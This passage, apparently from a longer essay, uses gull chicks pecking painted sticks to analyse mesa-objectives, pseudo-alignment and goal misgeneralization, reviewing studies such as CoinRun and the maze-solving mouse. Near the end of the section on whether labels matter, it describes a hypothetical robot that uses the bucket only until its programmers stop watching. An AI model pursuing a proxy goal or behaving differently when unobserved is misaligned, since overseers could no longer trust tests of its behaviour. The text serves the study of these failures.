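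The pad experiment could test this. A chick that had never eaten could make a spot appear by stepping on a pad, while a partner chick saw the same spots at the same times whatever it did. If the first chick came to step on its pad more than its partner did, it would be working for the spot, and no past meal could explain why. It might still have hatched expecting spots to bring food, as chick A does. To check, the experimenter would have to teach it that the spot never brings food and the grey stick always does, and then see which it walked to.

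## What are the base objective and the mesa-objective under each reading?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective", which AI safety researchers use to describe a system that pursues something other than what its makers selected it for. They illustrated the terms with biological evolution, though they did not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. The gull chick is a good test case because the three readings disagree about whether it has an objective and, if so, what that objective is.

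### What a system is for and what it aims at

Engineers choose a criterion for a neural network, such as points in a game, and a training process adjusts the network until it scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the **base objective**.

A trained network may have no objective of its own. "Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"), and the objective it uses in the search is its **mesa-objective**. For example, a network that worked out several routes through a maze and took the shortest would be a mesa-optimizer.

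A bottle cap has a purpose, which is to keep water in the bottle, but it has no goal because no search goes on inside it. Its designer did the searching, by considering different ways to hold water in.

The **behavioral objective** is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour alone. Formally, it is what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the objective that would explain a system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioral objective, though it may only be "behave like a bottle cap".

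The dummy experiments measured something close to the chick's behavioral objective, which is roughly to peck at thin, red or strongly patterned things that move at eye level. This behavioral objective is the same under all three readings, but the mesa-objective depends on what happens inside the chick.

Hubinger and colleagues say that most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans also carry out such heuristics, but their brains search for ways to reach goals as well. A gull chick is somewhere between a plant and a person, and whether the term "mesa-objective" applies to it depends on where it falls between them.

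### Red doors and red spots

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example that closely resembles the chick. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its base objective is to reach a door, but a second objective would earn the same score in these mazes:

- *O*_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise
- *O*_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

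Now someone puts the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. If it goes to the blue doors, its objective still agrees with the base objective there, so it is robustly aligned. If it goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, because the two objectives agreed only in its past experience. It may also fail to cope with the new mazes and reach neither.

The red objects correspond to the painted stick. Hubinger and colleagues can say that their agent's objective is to reach red things because they made the agent up, but we don't know what objective the chick has, if any. An agent that wanted to reach doors, and took every red thing for a door, would also go to the red objects. So would an agent that wanted nothing and simply steered towards red.

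The example also differs from the nest because the doors themselves are red, whereas the chick's food is a short distance from the spot. In a closer example from the paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the light will both press as often as they can. The reward comes with the light, so the delay shows that the light is rewarded rather than the press. But a process that selects agents only by what they do may still fail to separate the two agents. Similarly, a chick that likes pecking spots and a chick that wants food could eat equally well in the nest.

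### Two candidates for the base objective

To compare the chick's objective with the base objective, we first have to decide what the base objective is. Hubinger and colleagues say that evolution selects organisms, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness. This is how well an organism spreads its genes, including the copies its relatives carry.

"Getting fed" is a narrower candidate for the base objective, and probably the one most people have in mind when they call pecking the stick a failure. A breeder who kept only the chicks that got the most food would be selecting for it. It is also the natural choice if, during the chick's own life, food strengthens the pecks that bring it.

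The table shows what follows from each choice. It assumes, for now, that a chick with a goal searches for ways to reach it.

| | Base objective: genetic fitness | Base objective: getting fed |
|---|---|---|
| **Misidentification reading** (the chick wants to get fed) | The objectives differ, but the chick pecks the stick because of a mistake | The objectives match, and the chick is wrong about the stick |
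| **Cue-goal reading** (the chick wants the red spot) | The objectives differ: the spot stands in for food, which stands in for fitness | The objectives differ: the spot stands in for food |
| **Reflex reading** (the chick wants nothing) | There is no mesa-objective | There is no mesa-objective |

**Reflex, with either base objective.** Like the bottle cap, the chick has no mesa-objective to compare with the base objective. Changing the base objective only changes what we say the peck is for. Pecking the stick is a failure of robustness, because a response that works in the nest stops working outside it, but the chick is not pursuing the wrong thing.

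If the chick wants to get fed and misidentifies the stick, its mesa-objective matches the base objective, and only its perception has failed. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from *suboptimality alignment*, in which a system has the wrong objective and does well only because of some defect. Their example is a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. The robot would stop cleaning if it learned the truth, whereas learning the truth about the stick would help the chick get fed.

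This cell is correct only if the chick's target is food. If the target is a parent's bill, the chick has both a false belief about the stick and a goal that is only a proxy for food, so the base objective and the mesa-objective no longer match.

**Misidentification, with genetic fitness.** The base objective (genetic fitness) and the mesa-objective (getting fed) differ here, but the difference isn't why the chick pecks the stick. A chick that somehow cared about fitness directly would still peck a stick that it took for its parent. The difference would matter in other cases, such as when a chick takes a fish from a starving sibling and gets fed, but may lower its inclusive fitness.

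**Cue-goal, with getting fed.** This is *proxy alignment*, in which a system pursues something that stands in for the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe two special cases, again with cleaning robots:

- In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the mesa-objective causes the base objective to go up. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors leaves them clean, until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.
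- In *instrumental alignment*, the system advances the base objective as a means to its own. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans floors because that is the easiest way to get some, until it discovers the soil in a potted plant.

The cue-goal chick is a case of side-effect alignment. It wants to peck the red spot, and its pecking has the side effect of making the parent regurgitate. Pecking the stick satisfies the chick just as well but produces no food. But the chick also has to swallow the fish, and a chick that wanted only to peck red spots would leave it on the ground. The cue-goal reading therefore needs a second goal, or a reflex, to explain why the chick eats.

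**Cue-goal, with genetic fitness.** More steps separate the spot from fitness, because the spot leads to food, food to survival and survival to breeding. The spot on the stick doesn't lead to food, but the later steps could fail too.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest why selection might produce proxies like these. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less reasoning. This argument explains why a chick wouldn't want fitness itself, but not whether it wants food or red spots, since pursuing either takes little reasoning. It also makes the fitness column less useful, because almost any animal with a goal will have one that differs from fitness. The three readings are easier to distinguish when the base objective is getting fed.

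A third kind of pseudo-alignment, *approximate alignment*, makes two of the rows hard to tell apart. A system is approximately aligned if its objective is the base objective with some error, because the system had to represent it for itself. Suppose the breeder selects chicks for pecking at parents' bills, and a chick can represent a parent's bill only as a thin, red, moving thing. We could say that the chick wants bills but represents them crudely, or that it wants thin, red, moving things. Philosophers have the same problem with the frog's signal, but here it concerns the chick's goal.

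### Goals without search

The table is based on the assumption that a chick with a goal searches for ways to reach it, which may well be false. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an insect that mates with anything bearing a red dot, including the Japanese flag. He compares the insect to a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Both just carry out behaviour that an outside process gave them, without having drives or making plans. People, by contrast, got hunger from evolution but work out for themselves that there is cheese in the fridge.

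Alexander gives the insect as an example of something that is *not* an optimizer, so it belongs in the reflex row. But the rule he jokingly gives it is that anything with a red dot must be a female of its species, so the insect should mate with it. Read literally, that rule combines a false belief with a goal, which shows how easily a description of a reflex can turn into a description of a mistake.

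Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when selection would favour search over fixed heuristics. Suppose a base optimizer has *P* units of optimization to spend, and the system will face *N* situations that each need different behaviour. Building a system that can apply *x* units of search to whatever situation it is in costs *f*(*x*). The base optimizer divides the rest of its budget among the situations, so each one gets a total of

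(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Without search, each situation gets *P*/*N*, so search is worth building only if *N* is greater than *f*(*x*)/*x*. For example, if 10 units of search take 50 to build, there must be more than five situations.

Begging in a nest is roughly one situation repeated many times, so a heuristic should be enough. But a chick also has to hide, move around and pick up food, and if it has some ability to search for ways to do those things, it could use that ability for begging too. Hubinger and colleagues call the argument from repetition a toy model with questionable assumptions, so it is only weak evidence that the chick doesn't search.

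The more serious problem is that a system might have a goal without searching for ways to reach it. The chicks that ran after Hershberger's retreating food cup had a target but couldn't change how they approached it. The alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses such systems in *Selection vs Control*, which distinguishes selection, where a system tries many options and keeps the best, from control, where it gets one run and has to steer as it goes. Thermostats and plants are controllers. A guided missile probably is too, even if it uses a simple model of the world to track its target, because it follows formulas and doesn't compare plans. None of these has a goal under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski doesn't think the definition is wrong, but he suspects that systems become like agents before they begin to search.

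A goal without internal search doesn't fit cleanly anywhere in the table. If the chick is a controller, it has no mesa-objective, so it goes in the reflex row whatever it steers towards. A chick that steers towards food would then share a cell with one that steers towards red, even though they want different things and only one of them is wrong about the stick. If we put them in the upper rows instead, we credit them with a search they don't perform.

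A chick that passed the outcome devaluation test, by knocking the rod towards the food it still wanted, would be using what it knew about its actions and their results. That would not settle whether it was searching, because whether comparing two directions counts as a search depends on how we define the term.

Matthew Barnett gives an AI example in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A simulated spacecraft learns to land on pads that are always red during training, although the real marker of a pad is a pair of flags. It follows rules such as "if the red ground is to the left, fire the thrusters this way". If someone paints a crater red and the pads blue, the spacecraft will guide itself competently to the crater.

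The three readings of the chick also apply to Barnett's spacecraft. Barnett first describes it as mistaken about what counts as a landing pad. He then points out that it was right about where the red ground was, and that we could equally well say it had a different goal from ours. A commenter suggests that if we can switch between these descriptions so easily, perhaps neither the mistake nor the goal is really in the spacecraft.

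Barnett thinks that much more capable agents could work like this, with a set of if–then rules that call powerful subroutines. Hubinger replied that such an agent would still be optimizing, with the rules determining its objective, and that an agent probably needs search to be capable enough to be dangerous. Barnett answered that we could also describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of giving the outputs it gives, but that we would learn nothing from this about how it works.

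We could instead loosen the definition of "mesa-objective" to include any goal a system has, however the system pursues it. The steering chicks would then fit in the upper rows. But we could no longer identify the objective by finding the one the chick uses in its search, so we would need another way to tell whether its goal was food or the spot.

### Did the chick's goal fail, or its abilities?

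Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, avoid the problem of search by defining failures through behaviour. They say that a system is capable of a task in some setting if it can be quickly tuned to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in a new setting:

1. The system is capable of achieving the intended goal.
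2. Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

If the first condition fails, they call it capability misgeneralization. If a system simply breaks down, as one of their agents did when they turned its view upside down, that isn't goal misgeneralization either.

Suppose the intended goal is for the chick to get fed. When an experimenter holds up a stick and there is no food around, even a perfectly rational chick would go hungry. The first condition therefore fails, so the classic dummy experiments can't be examples of goal misgeneralization on any of the three readings.

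To apply the definition properly, we need a setting where the chick could get fed. If a hungry chick is between a ringed rod and a parent with food, and it goes to the rod, its behaviour fits "peck the rod" but not "get fed". We then need to know whether a little training would redirect it to the parent.

Shah and colleagues illustrate "quickly tuned" with an assistant that books flights by giving weights to cost, stops and night flying. Someone could quickly change the weights to make it choose the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it doesn't register that feature. A chick likewise has to register some difference between rods and parents before brief training can help. It probably does, since Ross-Smith's heavier chicks treated card heads and rods differently, but that doesn't show how quickly it would learn to choose the parent.

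If a few trials were enough, the chick would meet all three conditions, whichever reading was correct. Shah and colleagues do not require a system to represent a goal or to desire anything, so a chick acting by reflex could qualify. A chick that wanted food all along and mistook the rod for a parent could also qualify. Their definition is useful for identifying competent behaviour that goes wrong, but we can't use it to determine whether the chick made a mistake.

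Hubinger's later post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines an agent as *capability robust* if it performs well on its behavioral objective in new conditions. This definition has a similar limitation. If the chick's behavioral objective is to peck red, patterned things, the chick performs very well on the rod, whatever its reasons. One commenter also objected that the meaning of "well" is unclear.

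Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define the two failures less formally. In capability misgeneralization, a system acts incompetently in new conditions. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one. They explain why the difference matters by describing a system that plans with two learned models:

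- A transition model, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), predicts what state will follow if the system takes a certain action in its present state.
- A reward model, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), predicts how much reward a state will bring.

A chick has a faulty picture of the world if its transition model predicts that pecking the stick will produce fish. If its reward model instead gives a high score to touching something red, the chick can know that no fish will come and still peck, because the fault is in its goal.

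PlaNet, a planning agent that Ngo and colleagues discuss, has a third model, which infers the current state from the agent's observations. A chick could make a mistake at this step too, by concluding that a parent is present when it is looking at a stick. Misidentification could therefore be an error in this model or in the transition model, and either error is about the world, not the goal.

Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is faulty, improving the transition model can make things worse. Suppose a chick likes pecking red, patterned things and doesn't know that there is a ringed rod behind a tuft of grass. It pecks its parent's spot, the best target it knows of, and gets fed. Once it learns about the rod, it goes there and gets nothing to eat.

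*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about two objectives that recommend the same actions in every training situation. If everything the second objective recommends in some new situation is very bad by the standard of the first, then an agent that has a correct model of the world and is fully capable of pursuing the second will do perfectly in training and fail in the new situation. Better knowledge can't prevent this failure, because the agent's model of the world is already correct.

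If a chick wants food and briefly mistakes a rod for its parent, the fault lies in its abilities under Ngo and colleagues' contrast, but Shah and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralization. Current descriptions don't always separate false beliefs from wrong goals either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes goal misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, which could mean acquiring either one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticizes the definition for seeming to lump together several different failures.

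### Does it matter what we call it?

The chick pecks the stick and goes hungry under every reading, so for some purposes it makes no difference which one is right. Suppose a keeper is raising gull chicks by hand, and they keep pecking at a red-handled brush instead of eating from a dish of fish. The keeper can solve this by taking the brush away, whichever reading is correct.

The label matters if the keeper wants to release the chicks and can't control which red things they will meet. The keeper then has to change the chicks, and the readings suggest different ways to do it.

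| | What should help | What is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Misidentification reading** | Letting the chick learn that the brush brings no food and the dish does | Making the brush unpleasant, if the chick still takes the next red thing for food |
| **Cue-goal reading** | Making red things less attractive, or food more attractive | Teaching the chick which red things bring no food, since it isn't after food |
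| **Reflex reading** | Weakening the trigger, or training a different response to it | Changing what the chick knows or wants, if neither affects the trigger |

The same is true of artificial systems. Barnett warns that we can't expect his spacecraft to correct itself as it learns more about the world, because its failure doesn't come only from false beliefs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore checked that its agents' low scores came mainly from pursuing a proxy goal rather than a lack of ability, before counting higher scores as evidence that its method had prevented goal misgeneralization.

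Some remedies work for more than one kind of failure. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training, which for the maze agent would mean doors of many colours. That would discourage it both from wanting red things and from mistaking them for doors. But someone has to think of varying the colour in advance.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another overlap. Its agents propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. More accurate estimates make the agents less likely to favour problematic targets, which reduces both kinds of misgeneralization. This should help most when the problematic targets are out of reach. A stick in front of a chick's bill is easy to reach, so an accurate estimate would not stop a chick that wanted to peck it.

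The reply also assumes that systems that behave alike now will continue to do so. Alexander imagines a robot that is trained to throw strawberries into a metal bucket gleaming in the sun, but learns to throw them at the brightest thing around. If the robot is a bundle of reflexes, it will throw strawberries at a streetlight the first time its programmers test it at night, and they can retrain it. But a robot that wants strawberries near lights, and is clever enough to know it is being tested, might use the bucket until the programmers stop watching. A gull chick couldn't do this on any of the three readings, but if a system could, testing its behaviour might not reveal whether it had a reflex or a goal.

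## Can formal tests or a look inside separate the readings in trained agents?

A trained network is much easier to study than a gull chick because an experimenter can train hundreds of copies, put each one in thousands of situations, and read or change any number inside it. Researchers have done all of this with small agents in mazes and simple video games. They have also devised a formal test of whether a system is better described as having a goal or as following a rule. That distinction roughly separates the reflex reading from the other two.

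### Scoring moves as a rule or as a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we explain some things, such as a falling stone, mechanically, and others by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) formalise this contrast in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a *device* by a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by a goal it tries to achieve. We can describe any system either way, so they calculate which description makes its behaviour less surprising.

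1. Work out *D*, the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the fixed rules under consideration.
2. Work out *G*, the probability of the same moves averaged over all the goals under consideration. This assumes that an agent tends to make the best move for its goal, with some unknown rate of error.
3. Apply Bayes' rule. If both kinds of explanation start at 50%, the probability that the system is an agent is *G* / (*D* + *G*).

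Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. By their calculation, the triangle was almost certainly an agent when it went straight to a balloon, and almost certainly a device when it ran in circles or followed the walls. It still came out as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

The formulas are fairly simple if there are four possible moves and only one is best for each goal. Suppose a situation comes up *T* times, and the system makes its four moves *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* times. The score for rules in that situation is

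3! × *a*! *b*! *c*! *d*! / (*T* + 3)!

and *D* is the product of these scores over all situations. If *k* of the *T* moves were the best ones for some goal, that goal's score is

(1/3)^(*T* − *k*) × *k*! (*T* − *k*)! / (*T* + 1)!

and *G* is the average of these scores over all goals.

Under these formulas, we would learn little from a single peck. Suppose a chick can peck, crouch, turn or stand still, and we consider four goals, each best served by a different action. If the chick pecks once, the rules score 1/4. The goal that pecking serves scores 1/2 and the other three score 1/6 each, so the average for goals is also 1/4. The probability that the chick is an agent therefore stays at 50%.

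Ten pecks in a row at the same rod would raise the probability to 87%. But if we considered 100 goals, and pecking still served only one of them, the same ten pecks would lower it to 21%. The chick's behavior is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from our list of goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

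More varied behaviour is more informative. If a system reaches the same place from many starting points and around different walls, a goal may predict its moves much better than any simple rule. Even then, the test only compares descriptions of the system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network in the go-playing program AlphaGo that reacts to the board without searching ahead. It picks good moves and is far easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its weights. A sufficiently complicated and effective reflex could therefore count as an agent under this test, though not as an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

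The test is even less useful for choosing between the misidentification and cue-goal readings. It scores only the chicks' moves, and two chicks that want different things can make the same moves if their beliefs differ too.

### A definition of pursuing the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used this test to define goal misgeneralization. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in conditions unlike those of training, it earns little reward but its behaviour is on average more probable for an agent than for a device. Unlike Shah and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't depend on whether the system could quickly learn the intended task.

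To check the definition, they wrote four kinds of path through a small grid by hand, imitating different ways of succeeding or failing. In the table, a lower score means the description explains the path better.

| Path | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal in its usual place, and the path leads there** | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| **Goal moved, but the path leads to the old place** | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
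| **Start moved, and the path wanders at random until it meets the old route** | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| **Goal moved, and the path leads to the new place** | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates the wandering path from the other three, as Langosco and colleagues wanted. The path to the old place earns no reward, so it counts as goal misgeneralization. But an agent that wants the goal and thinks it is still in the old place could equally take that path. The definition counts that as misgeneralization too, because the candidate goals were all places on the grid and the calculation didn't represent false beliefs about where the goal was.

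Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and that sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose. For the agents they trained, they instead looked for a plausible objective that fitted the behaviour. They also say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, since an agent can misgeneralize without any internal search.

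### The agent that ran past the coin

The best known of these agents, from 2022, played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of each level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

In their introduction, they suggest that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, which describes a misidentification. Later they say it learned the objective of moving right, which is closer to the cue-goal reading. The behaviour alone fits both readings, as well as a rule such as "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way".

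The agent picked up the coin slightly more often than it would have by accident if the coin were invisible, so coins in new places probably had some effect on its behavior. When 2% of training levels had the coin in a random position, agents became much more likely to go for it. This shows that the same kind of network can learn to pursue coins. But those agents had the varied levels throughout training, so the result doesn't show that the original agent had already learned to recognize coins and was indifferent to them.

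The agent had two outputs. The policy chose its moves, and the other output estimated how much reward was still to come, which guided the policy's training. The estimate was highest near the end of the level, with no discernible difference between levels with and without a coin in view. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the agent had been trying to reach the place with the highest estimate, it should have stopped just before the wall, but it ran through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

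This counts against the agent wanting to be at the wall. It also makes it less likely that the agent was looking for a coin there, though it might have expected one further on. Either a desire to be as far right as possible or a rule for running right would explain the result, and the rule is the simpler explanation. The estimate is also a poor guide to what the agent wanted, because the agent did not use it to choose its moves.

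Another of their agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. This closely resembles a chick pecking a painted stick. The agent may have taken the pictures for keys it could collect, or it may have been drawn to anything that looked like a key.

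### Yellow, or one colour channel?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Like the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example, it seemed to follow colour. It may have wanted yellow things, or it may have mistaken the gem for the line.

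In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a problem with this experiment. The software shrank each picture of the maze before giving it to the agent, which sometimes erased objects. Lines disappeared about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so in many trials the picture showed only one object for the agent to go to.

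If lines and gems vanished independently, both were visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in 10%. By a rough calculation, an agent with no preference would reach the gem first about 65% of the time if it went to the only object it could see and chose at random when it saw both or neither. So the vanishing lines weaken the result, but they probably don't explain all of it.

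Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always large enough to see. They trained over 1,000 agents, including 100 that learned to find a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the mazes they trained in. Most of these 100 still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many but not all of the agents preferred it to the gem.

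The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green grid. On a black background, a yellow gem appears in that grid but a red line doesn't, so the agent goes to the gem because it can't see anything else. An agent that uses only the red grid sees the red line but not a green one.

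To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly. These choices accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

These results count against the idea that the agents wanted yellow as people see it, because an agent that uses only the green grid cannot represent yellow as distinct from green. The results leave open whether such an agent wants yellow lines but represents them crudely, wants things that are bright in the green grid, or follows a rule that steers it towards brightness. They do show that an experimenter should find out what an agent can detect before saying what it prefers.

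The colour channels don't fully explain the agents' preferences. Another 100 agents learned to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contained anything useful. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization, because the agents could detect the line through only one channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in that channel, the agents again split roughly evenly. One unusual agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well as colour. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agents with the same training can pursue different things, so it may be a mistake to ascribe a single goal to all of them.

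### Adding up the features

In a newer study of this kind, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that colour matters less than shape. They trained 298 maze agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of which the agents had never seen.

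The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used the scores to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of pairs. Training did not require this order, since each training maze contained only one goal object.

Brown and Young explain the scores with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. If an object has value *V*, the probability that the agent goes to it when it is alone in the maze is *e*^*V* / (1 + *e*^*V*). Training on an object raises its total value towards a fixed level. Suppose this level is 6, and that training raises the values of all the object's features equally. (In the full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of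 another.)

| | Trained on a red cross | Trained on a red cross, then a red ring | Trained only on a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of red** | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| **Value of a cross** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Value of a ring** | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

When the second stage begins, red is already worth 3, so the value of a red ring has to rise by only 3 more, and red and the ring shape share that increase. The ring shape ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If this agent later sees a blue cross and a blue ring, it should usually go to the cross, even though it most recently learned to find a ring. Brown and Young saw both effects in their real agents, where early values persisted and existing values limited the growth of new ones.

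This description suits the cue-goal reading because it attaches value directly to crosses and to redness. But the same equation could describe the beliefs of an agent that wants only reward and treats each feature as evidence that an object provides it. If the evidence adds up in the usual way, *V* is the logarithm of the odds that the object provides reward, and the same formula gives the probability that it does. The agent would then go to the blue cross because it overestimated the chance of a reward. The model predicts choices well on either interpretation, so we can't use its success to decide between them.

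### Editing the signal for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a small region in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

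Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after they allowed for the length of the route. If the agent weighed only how far it had to walk, the straight-line distance should make no further difference. Cheese that is close on the screen seems to attract the agent more strongly, as we would expect from a triggered response, though "wanting" a cue could also depend on its nearness.

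About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the cheese's position. To check that the network used them, the researchers replaced those channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. At the point where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, this changed its most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

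They could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. When they set one point in one channel to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, even though there was no cheese there. This didn't always work, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

This edit is like making a chick peck at empty air by stimulating its detector directly. We could say that it gave the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues more often describe the network in terms of goals, and refer to its "internal motivational API", a set of controls for what it pursues. Either description fits, because the signal both indicates a place and sends the mouse there, much like the states that Millikan thinks both represent how things are and direct action.

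In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, either because it stopped wanting the cheese or because it stopped seeing it. They report that the edit often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving cheese at that location. Adding the difference did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. This fits a signal that means "cheese here" slightly better than one that sets how much the mouse wants cheese, since signaling the same cheese twice would add nothing. But the result would be the same if the mouse's desire were already as strong as it could be.

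Separating the mouse's perception of cheese from its desire for cheese would require a network that uses information about cheese in a second way. Suppose a mouse had learned to go to cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others. Editing the network to remove its perception of cheese should disrupt both behaviors, while removing its desire should leave it able to avoid cheese. In Mini and colleagues' mazes, the mouse had no reason to do anything with cheese except go to it.

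### Reading the agent's own map

Language models can do many things with the same information, so their beliefs may be easier to separate from their goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mazes written out as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. In some mazes, it had to use a key to open a door on the way, which it always did.

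They then took away the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In other mazes, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. So the model was drawn to the key even when the key was useless.

The model may have thought it needed the key, or keys may have attracted it regardless. Arghal and colleagues' method could in principle tell these apart. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it. The maps were rough but preserved the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the maps.

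With a map like this, an experimenter can judge a move against what the agent seems to believe as well as against the real maze. If a move is wrong in the real maze but right on the agent's map, the fault is probably in the map. If the model represented a door that wasn't there, that would be good evidence that it pursued the useless key by mistake. If its map was accurate and it went for the key anyway, the cue-goal and reflex readings would be more plausible. The probe would have to be reliable, though, and the network may not use the information that a probe can read. Mini and colleagues' edits are stronger evidence that the network uses the signal, because changing the signal changed the behaviour.

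*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is much more sceptical about finding goals inside networks. Its authors trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to identify the task from a network's weights, but the probes failed. They argue that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, so the goal may leave no common trace.

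This result is a fair warning against expecting a goal to look the same in every network. But it concerns raw weights, and the probes may have been unsuited to the problem, as the paper acknowledges. Two networks with very different weights can do the same thing, just as two programs with different code can, and we may still be able to follow what each network does while it runs. Mini and colleagues, for example, found the cheese signal by watching the network's activity as the cheese moved.

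### Targets that don't exist

Some agents are built with separate parts for beliefs and goals, which makes a mistake easier to identify. The agents in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, propose their own targets, some of which are impossible, either permanently or from where the agent is.

According to the thesis, most such agents accept whatever targets they generate, so they pursue some that they can never reach. The thesis compares this to delusion. Adding an evaluator that rejects infeasible targets significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

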